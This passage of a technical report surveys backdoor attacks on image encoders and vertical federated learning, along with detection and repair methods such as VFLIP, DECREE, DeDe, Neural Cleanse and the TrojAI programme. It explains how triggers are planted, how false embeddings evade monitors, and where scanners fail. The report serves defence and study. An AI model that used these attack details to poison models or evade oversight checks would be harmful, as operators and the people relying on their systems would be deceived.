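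An operator who can query *e* can run experiments instead of waiting for evidence. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) masks more and more of a suspicious image and encodes each version. With an ordinary image, the embedding changes gradually, so the series forms one cluster. With a triggered image, the trigger dominates at first and the embedding barely changes. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the embedding jumps and the series splits into separate clusters. The test doesn't use a list of known triggers, but it relies on the trigger dominating the encoder in this way. Childress and colleagues note that adding random noise to inputs can also disable triggers that must match exactly, while more robust ones survive.

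### True outcomes that arrive later

An operator who sees only *z* and *y* may still learn the true outcome from another source. For example, a bank finds out about fraud when a customer disputes a payment, and a hospital gets a laboratory result. This evidence does not pass through the encoder, so the argument about *z* does not apply to it.

Detection can come very late, however. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier that grew less accurate as conditions changed, with no attacker involved. Monitors on its 22 input features gave no useful warning. One raised scattered alarms unrelated to the size of the change, another raised none, and tests on the three most important features found nothing. A monitor that compared predictions with true outcomes raised an alarm soon after accuracy began to fall, if it received the outcomes immediately. With the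 delays of months or years that are realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm during the simulation.

When correct labels are unavailable, some operators estimate accuracy from the classifier's own confidence. If its confidence is 90% on 1,000 requests, they expect about 900 correct labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that these estimates become biased, and typically too high, when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so the method is least reliable when operators most need it. A backdoor makes this problem worse because the classifier computes its confidence from *z*, and it will give a very confident label to a false embedding in the middle of the speed-limit region.

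Outcomes can also be missing for only some decisions. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), outcomes that arrive late for reasons unrelated to the model or the true label make an accuracy estimate out of date but not otherwise wrong. The estimate becomes biased when the model's decision affects which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a lender will eventually see the defaults if a trigger makes its model approve bad loans, but if the trigger makes the model reject good applicants, the lender never learns that they would have repaid.

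Operators can avoid this bias by investigating a random sample of requests, but such a sample will usually miss rare events. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten triggered requests, the firm would have to check about 260,000 of its million. A monitor can reduce that number despite its false alarms. In the best case, with *d* = 0.9, checking the 10,000 requests that set off alarms would find about nine of the ten.

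A wrong label alone is not enough to identify a backdoor, because a classifier that is 97% accurate makes about 30,000 ordinary mistakes in a million requests, and the attack adds at most ten. An investigator would have to notice that several mistakes share the same wrong label and the same odd mark, which again requires seeing the photographs.

### Test inputs with known answers

The operator can also send its own photographs, called canary inputs, through the entire pipeline and compare the results with known answers. These photographs have to enter at the start, because a test embedding fed straight to the classifier would skip the component being tested. The delivery company could run this test in its vans without revealing any private pictures.

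Canary inputs are good at detecting change. If the firm stored the embeddings of 100 test photographs when it first installed the encoder, a later replacement would almost certainly produce different embeddings, even if the labels stayed the same. This would flag a backdoored encoder that arrived in an update, since changing the weights usually shifts ordinary embeddings at least slightly. But harmless updates also shift them, so a difference is only a reason to investigate. The test would miss a backdoor that was present from the beginning, because the stored embeddings would come from the backdoored encoder and keep matching. It may also miss a backdoor that the compiler adds as a separate piece of code, which may leave the results for ordinary pictures unchanged.

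A canary input, like an acceptance test, exposes the backdoor itself only if it contains the trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many random tests are needed to include such an input. If a share *ε* of test inputs contains the trigger, the operator needs about ln(1/*η*)/*ε* tests to include at least one with probability 1 − *η*. For example, if one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, the operator needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of including one.

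The danger grows when triggers are rarer in testing than in use. Srivastava gives an example that involves no attacker, in which a self-driving car is tested on data containing little snow and then used by an owner who drives in snow every day. Suppose the trigger occurs in one test input out of 100,000 but in one real request out of ten, and always causes an error. After 10,000 random tests, any estimate of the real error rate will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average in the worst case.

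Choosing each test based on earlier results may not help either. Srivastava shows that if triggers are scattered unpredictably over a share *ε* of all possible inputs, *m* tests find one with probability at most *mε*, however the tester chooses them. Real triggers may be less scattered, and a tester who suspects stickers on stop signs can photograph stop signs with stickers. But a tester cannot list every possible trigger. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments could cover only some of the possible backdoors, even in a much more favourable setting where an authority chooses the training data and the architecture, then checks whether the company that trained the model added a backdoor. An honest company could also fail the check, for instance by misreading the training instructions.

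## Systems in which the component's inputs are private by design

An operator who can see the raw input can at least check whether the label fits it. In vertical federated learning, however, the operator has agreed in advance never to see part of the input, because several organisations train one classifier on their combined data without showing each other their records.

### A bank, a retailer and one classifier

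Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. It knows their account balances and how its earlier loans turned out. An online retailer knows what many of the same people buy and whether they pay on time. Privacy law may stop the retailer from handing over these records, but each company can run its own encoder and share only embeddings. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same pair of companies as its example. This kind of federated learning is called "vertical" because the parties hold different columns of one table, which contain different facts about the same customers. In horizontal federated learning, the parties hold the same kinds of facts about different customers, as two regional banks would.

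If *x*_B stands for the bank's records on a customer and *x*_R for the retailer's, the system computes

*y* = *c*(*e*_B(*x*_B), *e*_R(*x*_R)),

where *e*_B and *e*_R are the two encoders and *c* is the classifier. The bank, as the operator, runs *c*, and the retailer's encoder is an upstream component whose inputs the bank cannot see.

The companies first find the customers they share, using a cryptographic method that keeps the rest of their customer lists secret. A round of training then has five steps:

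1. The bank picks a batch of customers and sends the retailer their identifiers.
2. Each company runs its encoder on its own records, and the retailer sends its embeddings to the bank.
3. The bank joins the two embeddings for each customer end to end, runs the classifier, and compares the predictions with what happened to the loans.
4. The bank adjusts the classifier. It also calculates how the retailer's embeddings should change to reduce the error, and sends the retailer these corrections, called gradients.
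5. Each company uses the gradients for its own embeddings to adjust its encoder.

To assess a new applicant after training, the bank sends the applicant's identifier to the retailer, receives an embedding and runs the classifier, so the retailer has to take part in every prediction.

| Stage | What the bank sees | What the retailer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Its own records, the loan outcomes, both embeddings, the classifier | Its own records, encoder and embeddings, and the gradients for those embeddings |
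| Prediction | Its own records, both embeddings, the label | The applicant's identifier, its own records and its own embedding |

Even this much sharing leaks information. The gradients depend on the loan outcomes, so they can reveal something about who repaid. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that reconstruct the original data from embeddings. Making the embeddings reveal less protects customers, but it also leaves the bank with less to inspect. Even if the bank could reconstruct the data, that would not expose a dishonest retailer, because a false embedding would yield the records of whatever customer it describes, who need not be the applicant.

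Canary inputs do not work well here either. The bank has no test records of its own to send through *e*_R, which runs only on the retailer's data. It can request embeddings for customers whose loans ended years ago, but it does not know what their true records would produce.

Wu and colleagues report very few real deployments of such systems so far, most commonly with two parties. WeBank in China uses the method to assess loans to small businesses. One obstacle is matching records. In a sample from 100,000 public databases, Wu and colleagues found that only 0.2% of the potentially useful pairs matched completely. These databases came from Wikidata, so the figure is weak evidence about a bank and a retailer that can match customers by telephone number.

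### What a dishonest partner could do

The retailer, or an intruder who controls its encoder, might want the bank to approve loans to certain people. In the simplest kind of classifier, each company's embedding adds a separate amount to a total score, and the bank approves the loan if the total is above zero. Suppose the bank's own data contribute −3 for one applicant, and honest embeddings from the retailer contribute between −2 and +2. To get this applicant approved, the retailer would have to send an embedding unlike any honest one, which the bank has a fair chance of noticing. If the bank's data contributed −1 instead, an embedding typical of a reliable customer would be enough. That embedding may look ordinary, and by the earlier bound on detection from embeddings, the bank would then have little chance of detecting it.

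Xuan and colleagues tested an attacker who controls one of two parties and knows one example of the target label. The attacker altered 1% of the training examples. Triggered inputs received the target label in 95% of cases on CIFAR-10, 93% on ImageNet photographs, and 99% on both breast-tissue images and film reviews. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 2.4 percentage points for the tissue images and by less than one point for the others.

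In *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023), the attacker has a small set of labelled examples, such as 40 images for CIFAR-10. (Xuan and colleagues also call their attack BadVFL, but this report uses the name only for the 2023 attack by Naseri and colleagues.) The attack succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy from 81% to 77%. On Criteo, a dataset of online ad clicks, it succeeded 79% of the time and lowered accuracy from 71% to 67%. When the attacker altered less of the CIFAR-10 data, the success rate dropped to 61% and accuracy did not fall.

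Most of these experiments simulated two parties by splitting each picture into left and right halves and giving one half to each party. Real companies are unlikely to hold data divided this way.

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't tamper with training. The attacker follows every rule until training ends, then sends false embeddings only when the operator asks for predictions. The attack needs one labelled example per class. With three or four parties supplying embeddings, one of them dishonest, it succeeded 85% to 94% of the time on four image datasets and 100% of the time on the Criteo dataset. Adding honest parties weakened the attack, and with 32 parties it succeeded 54% of the time on one of the image datasets.

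"Backdoor" is a loose term for this attack, because the models contain no hidden behaviour. The dishonest party changes only the message it sends, so an inspector could search the training data, the classifier and even the retailer's encoder and find nothing wrong. For the bank, that arguably makes the attack worse than a backdoor.

### The attacks on realistic data

In August 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues argued in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that research on these attacks no longer reflected practice. They objected first to what attackers are assumed to know. A bank does not have to tell its partner what it is predicting, how many labels there are or what the labels mean. Yet every attack they reviewed relies on some such knowledge, usually a few examples of the target label, and they concluded that none of these attacks is feasible without it.

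Researchers disagree about how much an attacker needs to know, or is likely to know, about the labels. *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents its attack as needing no labels, because the gradients already reflect them, but Zhao and colleagues count it among the attacks that require knowledge of the target class. Liu and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to have a few labelled examples, since partners typically share some before training. In the case of the bank and the retailer, it does seem too strict to assume that the retailer knows nothing about the labels. A retailer that supplies data for lending decisions probably knows what the data is for, and it may know of some customers who failed to repay.

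Zhao and colleagues then gave the attackers the knowledge they wanted and retested nine attacks, using the same training settings where possible. They used CIFAR-10 and five datasets that divide naturally between parties: Satellite (satellite images), KUHAR (motion-sensor readings), PTB-XL (heart recordings), Vehicle (sensor readings from passing vehicles), and NUSWIDE (features of web pictures and their tags). The nine attacks did not include the triggerless attack.

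Their success rate is an average over all true classes, including the target class, so a perfectly accurate classifier that ignores the trigger still scores 1 divided by the number of labels. The table lists this baseline beside the results. BackSplitVFL is another of the nine attacks. All figures from the fourth column onwards are percentages.

| Data | Parties | Labels | Baseline with no backdoor | BadVFL | Attack by Xuan and colleagues | BackSplitVFL | Average of nine attacks |
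|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 57.2 | 88.0 | 52.3 |
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 26.2 | 100.0 | 37.3 |
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 72.1 | 20.5 |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 73.6 | 98.8 | 49.5 |
| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 33.3 | 36.6 | 93.3 | 87.6 | 73.7 |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 2 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 99.2 | 82.0 | 82.8 |

BadVFL had essentially no effect on the realistic datasets. The attack by Xuan and colleagues worked very well on two of them, fairly well on a third, and no better than chance on the other two. The drop on CIFAR-10, from the 85% that Naseri and colleagues reported to 15.5%, shows how much the result depends on choices that an attacker inside a real partnership would not control. It does not mean the original number was wrong, because the measures and training settings differ from those in the original papers.

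Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong, but in their own results BackSplitVFL succeeded at least 72% of the time on every dataset. However, it needs several examples of the target label, and on Satellite it lowered the classifier's ordinary macro-F1 score from 66.8 to 57.2. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100, accounts for both missed cases and false ones, and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.) When the attack targeted all four Satellite labels at once, it succeeded completely for the most common label and failed for the other three.

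Nearly all the attacks did best when they targeted Satellite's most common label. If that holds elsewhere, the bank would be more vulnerable, because most borrowers repay, which makes "will repay" both the most common label and the one a dishonest partner would want.

Other results suggest that an attacker could not count on success. The success rate of one attack on Vehicle fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive passes through the training data, then returned to 100% two passes later. The attack by Shen and colleagues lost more than 25 points on Vehicle when the quality of its label information fell by 20%, and it failed on Satellite even with perfect labels. Two attackers helped each other when they had the same target and interfered with each other when their targets differed.

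### Comparing one party's embeddings with another's

The bank has an advantage over the traffic-sign firm because it receives embeddings from more than one source. If its own records describe someone deep in debt and the retailer's embedding describes a wealthy customer, the bank can investigate the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues point out that only the label holder can make this comparison, since each of the other parties sees only its own embeddings.

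Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, turned the idea into a defence. They train a model to predict each party's embedding from any other party's. If *z*ᵢ is the embedding that party *i* sent, and *p*ⱼᵢ is the prediction of it from party *j*'s embedding, the suspicion score is

*s*ⱼᵢ = ‖*p*ⱼᵢ − *z*ᵢ‖.

A score above a threshold counts as a vote by *j* against *i*. The threshold is the average score for party *i* during training plus about two standard deviations. VFLIP discards any embedding that gets more than *N*/2 votes, where *N* is the number of parties. The model then rebuilds all the embeddings from the ones that remain, and the classifier uses the rebuilt versions.

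The vote explains why Cho and colleagues assume that attackers make up less than half of the parties. With three attackers among eight parties, five honest parties can vote against each attacker, which is just enough. With four attackers, only four honest votes remain, and the attackers' embeddings pass. With two parties, the commonest arrangement, an embedding can never get more than one vote, so the rule cannot discard anything. The bank would learn at most that the two embeddings disagree. (VFLIP still rebuilds both embeddings, so it can change the prediction.)

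In its designers' tests, VFLIP cut the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. With four parties, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about two to three points. Three of the five datasets again consisted of pictures cut into pieces, which favors the method because one part of a picture is a good predictor of the next. A bank's data predict a retailer's data much less well. The bank wants the retailer's embeddings because they contain information its own records lack, and a consistency check can't verify that information.

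A simpler check examines one party's embeddings at a time. Zhao and colleagues took the largest absolute value in each embedding and compared it with the same party's embeddings from training. When an attack worked well, the resulting score ranked triggered embeddings as more suspicious than ordinary ones almost every time. For attacks that mostly failed, it did so only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The check worked nearly as well when the label holder did not know the true labels.

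This is the most encouraging result for operators, though false alarms remain a problem when triggers are rare. Most of the attacks also weren't designed to keep their embeddings within the normal range. Liu and colleagues tried a similar check on the triggerless attack, flagging any embedding larger than the largest one that the same party had sent late in training. The attack's success rate fell to almost zero on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only to 36% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CINIC-10, a larger collection of the same kind as CIFAR-10. Genuine embeddings of complex pictures vary more in size, which leaves more room for false ones to pass the check.

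### Why the bank cannot simply drop the retailer

If the checks persuade the bank that the retailer is cheating, the bank can't easily disconnect the suspect component, as an operator would in most computer systems. The classifier takes two embeddings for every applicant, and the bank has trained it to use them together. Zhao and colleagues consider exclusion impractical because the parties would typically have to rebuild the whole system from scratch. Any other partners would also have to take part in the new training, since their encoders adapted to the old classifier. Afterwards, the bank would still lack the information that made the partnership worthwhile. If the suspicion was a false alarm, the bank would have rebuilt the system and lost that information to remove an honest partner.

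The bank can't repair the retailer's encoder either. Hu, Chen and Wang write in *FILTER* that this lack of control over the whole model is a particular difficulty for defenders. Most proposed defences therefore try to limit the damage while keeping every party in the system, and they differ in the information they require.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for finding triggers, searches a model's inputs. Naseri and colleagues explain that it fails against BadVFL because the label holder has only embeddings. They got better results by looking for unusual training embeddings within each class, which cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 34%. But they told the defender what share of the data the attacker had altered, which a bank would not know. Adding random noise to the embeddings doesn't require knowing this, and it cut the success rate to 42% with almost no loss of accuracy.

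Zhao and colleagues retested eight defences, four of them designed for vertical federated learning: VFLIP, VFLMonitor, GBD and UBD. VFLMonitor examines the most likely labels according to each party's embedding. GBD comes from *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (2025). *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen et al., 2025) describes UBD as needing no access to the entire model or dataset. The table shows results for the two-party Vehicle data, averaged over the nine attacks. The scores are macro-F1, and the expected attack success rate with no backdoor is about 33%.

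| Defence | What the label holder needs | Score on ordinary requests | Attack success (%) | Score on triggered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.7 | 73.7 | 35.7 |
| VFLIP | Every party's embeddings, and normal ones for reference | 22.4 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| VFLMonitor | Reference embeddings, and a setting tuned to the data | 62.5 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| GBD | Reference embeddings | 81.1 | 37.6 | 32.1 |
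| UBD | Reference embeddings, and an attacker with only one target label | 83.1 | 72.1 | 31.6 |
| Noise in the gradients | Only the gradients it sends, and a suitable amount of noise | 82.7 | 57.2 | 53.7 |
| Rescaling the embeddings | Only the embeddings it receives | 84.7 | 73.8 | 42.5 |

Clean reference embeddings are hard to get because the bank's only source is the retailer it has doubts about. Zhao and colleagues say that all four specialised defences rely on such references, explicitly or implicitly. This may slightly overstate VFLIP's reliance on them, since its designers trained it on data that included the attacker's embeddings.

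VFLIP seems to have stopped the attacks on Vehicle by breaking the classifier. Its success rates, 33.6% on Vehicle's three labels and exactly 50.0% on NUSWIDE's two, are what a classifier would get by giving every request the same label. The very low scores on ordinary requests also fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues mostly reused settings from CIFAR-10, whereas a bank would notice such a collapse and try other settings. The result is a reason not to use VFLIP as published, but it doesn't show how well a carefully tuned cross-party check would work.

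GBD came closest to stopping the attacks on Vehicle without harming ordinary predictions, but the classifier still got most triggered requests wrong. The bank would often get a different wrong answer instead of the one the attacker chose. Adding noise to the gradients worked better on NUSWIDE, where it cut attack success from 82.8% to 54.4%, close to the baseline of 50%. The score on triggered requests rose from 49.4 to 71.6, while the score on ordinary ones fell by only about two points. On PTB-XL, however, the same defence cut the score on ordinary requests from 41.9 to 14.2. Xuan and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that noise stopped their attack on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy but lowered accuracy on ImageNet by nearly 20 points.

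When the bank repairs an embedding by rebuilding it from its own data, the new embedding contains only what those data imply about the applicant. The repaired prediction can therefore be no better than the best one the bank could make without the retailer, which alone can supply the missing information. Attestation could help where repair cannot, by proving that an embedding came from the agreed encoder without revealing the customer's records, but it would not prove that the records were true.

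## Testing an encoder directly

The traffic-sign firm can test its encoder more thoroughly than the bank can because it has the encoder on its own machines. It can run the encoder on any picture, read all the weights, and search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape every such search, but the published attacks on encoders don't use backdoors of that kind.

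### Scanning the finished classifier

Researchers designed most backdoor scanners for classifiers, so the simplest test is to scan the encoder and the firm's classifier together as one model.

Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, which means working backwards from a label to a trigger that would produce it. For each of the forty signs, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give every picture that label. In a sound model, these changes should all be fairly large. If the model has a backdoor for "speed limit", a much smaller change will do for that label. Let *s*ₖ be the size of the change for label *k*, and *M* the median size over all labels. The anomaly index is

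|*s*ₖ − *M*| / (1.4826 × the median of |*s*ⱼ − *M*| over all labels *j*),

and Neural Cleanse flags a label if its change is unusually small and the index is above 2. Suppose the median change is 100 pixels, the sizes typically differ from it by 10, and "speed limit" needs only 40. The index for "speed limit" is then about 4.

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) raises the activity of one neuron at a time inside the model and checks whether the score of some label jumps regardless of the picture. If it does, ABS looks for an input pattern that activates the neuron, then measures how often this pattern produces the suspected label.

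MNTD uses a meta-classifier, a classifier whose inputs describe other models. The defender trains many clean and backdoored models, records their outputs on a chosen set of inputs, and trains the meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart.

Neural Cleanse and MNTD failed to detect BadEncoder when Jia and colleagues tried them on classifiers built on backdoored encoders. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index was 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for everyday objects, all below the detection threshold of 2. For MNTD, Jia and colleagues trained 400 example models and 50 meta-classifiers, then tested the meta-classifiers on 20 classifiers, half of them backdoored. The average accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. They suspect that MNTD failed because the attack does not interfere with the classifier's own training.

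They also adapted MNTD to examine encoders, and its accuracy on six encoders averaged 52%. They acknowledge that more example models might help, since MNTD's designers used up to 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored ones. Training that many encoders is hardly practical. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that one training method takes 48 hours per backdoored encoder. At that rate, 2,048 of them would take a single machine 11 years.

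The third defence Jia and colleagues tested, PatchGuard, limits how much any small patch can influence a label, and it can guarantee that some labels are correct whatever the patch looks like. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%, but the guarantee covered none of the test images, so the certified accuracy was zero.

Feng and colleagues found a more basic problem with scanning classifiers. They trained classifiers for three tasks on the same backdoored encoder, whose target was a picture of the digit one from the house-number collection.

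| Task | Includes the attacker's target | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners found the backdoor only in the task the attacker had chosen. They were arguably right about the other two classifiers, which have no label "one" for the attacker to exploit. But the firm would conclude that the encoder was safe, and might later use it to read house numbers. The misses are also a little surprising, because pictures with the trigger still have nearly identical embeddings. A traffic-sign classifier would probably give most of them the same label, which a scanner might have noticed.

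Neural Cleanse is unreliable even when the task includes the target. On house numbers, it gave a score of 2.18 here and 1.34 in the tests by Jia and colleagues, although both teams used BadEncoder's method on encoders trained on CIFAR10.

### DECREE

Feng and colleagues built DECREE to scan an encoder without a classifier, labels or any knowledge of the attacker's target. It relies on attacks like BadEncoder making the embeddings of triggered pictures similar to one another. The table shows the average cosine similarity, the measure Carlini and Terzis also used, among the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR10 pictures.

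| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

Adding the same mark to every picture makes the pictures slightly more alike, which explains the small rise in the clean encoder. With the backdoored encoder, the mark makes the next model's inputs almost identical for all the pictures.

The operator doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE has to search for something that has the same effect:

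1. It takes a batch of ordinary pictures, which need no labels.
2. It starts with a random pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Each picture *x* becomes *x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mt*, so a mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the pattern.
3. It runs the altered pictures through the encoder *e* and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings.
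4. It adjusts *m* and *t* repeatedly to make the mask as small as possible while keeping that average above 0.99.
5. It divides the size of the final mask by the largest size an input to the encoder can have, and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1.

Step 4 is a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*m*‖₁ subject to (1/*N*²) Σₚ Σ_q cos(*e*(*x*′ₚ), *e*(*x*′_q)) > 0.99,

where *N* is the number of pictures in the batch and ‖*m*‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the mask's values. A solution always exists, because a mask that covers everything turns all the pictures into the same picture. What matters is how little of the picture the mask has to cover. A clean encoder keeps different pictures apart until the pattern has replaced much of what they show, whereas a backdoored one brings them together after a small change.

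The search uses the encoder's gradients, so the operator needs white-box access. The operator also needs some images, ideally a small part of the encoder's training data, although images from another dataset worked about as well. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. Neural Cleanse and ABS took two to ten minutes, plus the time to train a classifier for them to scan.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones, an accuracy of 98.9%. The three it missed were versions of CLIP in which the attacker's target was a caption instead of a picture. A caption can have several wordings, which spreads out the triggered embeddings a little.

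These results come from strong backdoors. Where the target was a picture, Feng and colleagues included only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Two false alarms among 111 clean encoders are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate is about 1.8%, and one encoder in 10,000 on a hub has a backdoor, only about one in 180 flagged encoders would have one. False alarms matter less here than for a monitor that judges a million requests, because the firm scans one encoder and can choose another if DECREE flags it. But a hub that scanned every upload would have to investigate many honest publishers.

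DECREE assumes the trigger is fixed and universal, meaning the same mark works on every kind of picture. It therefore does not cover the 2018 attack by Ji and colleagues, where the trigger is one particular photograph. Later attacks also weaken the signal that DECREE measures. In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) tested DECREE on encoders from five attacks, and it identified only two as backdoored.

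### Checking one picture at a time

Hou and colleagues' own method examines each incoming picture and flags any that seems to have activated a backdoor in the encoder. It does not test the encoder itself for a backdoor.

DeDe trains a decoder to rebuild pictures from their embeddings. An embedding leaves out too much detail for this to work alone, so the decoder also sees a few small patches of the original picture. During training, 90% of the picture is usually hidden. In use, 99% is hidden, which forces the decoder to rely mainly on the embedding. If a stop sign with a trigger has the embedding of a speed-limit sign, the decoder will produce something like a speed-limit sign in the stop sign's colours, or a meaningless blur. DeDe measures the difference between the original picture *x* and the rebuilt picture *x̂*,

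error(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²,

and raises an alarm if the error is more than 1.5 times the average during training.

DeDe needs only black-box access to the encoder and unlabelled pictures to train the decoder. The pictures can come from a public collection, and up to about 1% of them can contain the trigger. But DeDe also needs the original picture when it tests an embedding, so the firm could not run it on embeddings from the delivery vans. The delivery company would have to run it inside the vans.

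A common measure for such detectors is the ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the five attacks, DeDe scored between 0.91 and 1.00 when trained on pictures from the same collection the attacker had used, and between 0.80 and 1.00 when trained on pictures from a different one. In a separate test, the attacker had also slipped triggered pictures into the classifier's training data. Filtering with DeDe reduced attack success from at least 95% to below 5% for four attacks, and to 30.5% for the fifth.

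False alarms are a bigger problem for DeDe than for DECREE, because DeDe judges every request. In the tests with matching training pictures, it wrongly flagged none of the ordinary pictures for one attack and between 2.4% and 14.9% for the others. Even 2.4% would mean 24,000 false alarms in the firm's million requests. For every attack, the share of triggered pictures DeDe missed was almost exactly equal to the share of ordinary pictures it flagged. This suggests that the researchers set the alarm threshold for these figures after seeing the results, which an operator who has never seen a triggered picture cannot do.

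*BackdoorIDS*, the masking test described earlier, also judges one picture at a time but needs no training and no extra pictures.

### Repair without a known trigger

An operator who distrusts an encoder can usually download another. Repairing it makes more sense if it does something no other encoder does, or if several products already depend on its embeddings.

One approach is distillation, where the operator trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the old one (the teacher) on clean pictures. These pictures don't contain the trigger, so the student isn't trained to copy the behaviour that the attacker hid. The operator needs only black-box access to the teacher, but must have plenty of clean pictures and enough computing power to train a new encoder.

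*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation, pruning (removing suspicious neurons) and further training among the repairs that a US government research programme explored. It concludes that these methods can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee that a repaired model is clean. Distillation also helped with detection, because a statistical test could pick up differences between a backdoored teacher and the students trained from it. This was one of the programme's most successful methods for cases with little data.

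A backdoor is easier to remove if a scanner can reconstruct its trigger, because the defender can then train the model to ignore that trigger. One TrojAI team did this with text models and cut the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

Another kind of repair corrects an encoder's embeddings without changing the encoder. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that large encoders from different makers tend to represent the same pictures as similar to each other. The method runs each picture through the suspect encoder and two trusted ones, and trains a network to give a low score *E* to embeddings of the same picture and a high score to embeddings of different pictures.

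How well this can work depends on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is the suspect encoder's embedding and *R* the trusted encoders' embeddings, then for the ideal score

(average *E* when *S* and *R* come from unrelated pictures) − (average *E* when they come from the same picture) ≥ *I*(*S*; *R*),

where *I*(*S*; *R*) is the mutual information. The more the encoders have in common, the wider the gap. If the actual gap is *γ* and a parameter *κ* limits how widely the scores vary, a threshold halfway between the two averages gives each kind of error with probability at most exp(−*γ*²/8*κ*²). For *γ* = 8*κ*, this is about 0.03%.

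The theorem applies to pictures paired at random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. The embedding of a speed-limit sign fits a photograph of a stop sign much better than the embedding of a cat would, so the gap for the firm's attacker would probably be smaller than the average.

A related network repairs suspect embeddings. It learns to remove noise that the researchers have added to embeddings, using the trusted embeddings as a guide, and then moves a suspect embedding towards one that fits the trusted ones. Across seven attacks on encoders trained only on images, this repair reduced average attack success from 99.18% to 3.43%. The share of triggered pictures that received the correct label rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence. For two attacks on image-text encoders, attack success fell to zero, and 54.8%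 of triggered pictures received the correct label.

The operator needs the original pictures, black-box access to the suspect encoder, clean pictures for training, and encoders it can trust. The last requirement is awkward because the trusted encoders in these experiments also came from public sources. In a further test, Chen and colleagues used four trusted encoders and put a backdoor in one at a time. The attack success rate stayed at zero for three of the four but rose to 25.7% for the other. When two had backdoors, the rate ranged from zero to 78.2%, depending on which two.

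A firm that already has two good encoders it trusts could also build its classifier on one of those instead.

### The TrojAI programme

The studies so far mostly report how well researchers did on encoders they had prepared themselves. TrojAI set a harder test, in which teams submitted sealed software and evaluators ran it on models the teams had never seen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, started the programme in 2020 and added work on repair in 2022. TrojAI partly funded DECREE, but the programme's main contests used complete models that classify images, find objects or process text.

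Reese and colleagues describe two main ways of finding a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has similar models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor become too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

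The results below are for three trigger-inversion scanners, or close relatives of them, from a team led by Purdue University.

| Scanner | Type of model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | Text models, 3,839 in total | About 0.9 |
| ODSCAN | Object detectors, two contest rounds | 0.951 and 0.926 |
| BAIT | Large language models, one contest round | 1.00 |

Speed was part of the difficulty. In one round, a scanner had ten minutes for each object detector, but older methods such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN took a few minutes because it discarded unpromising combinations of objects and labels early.

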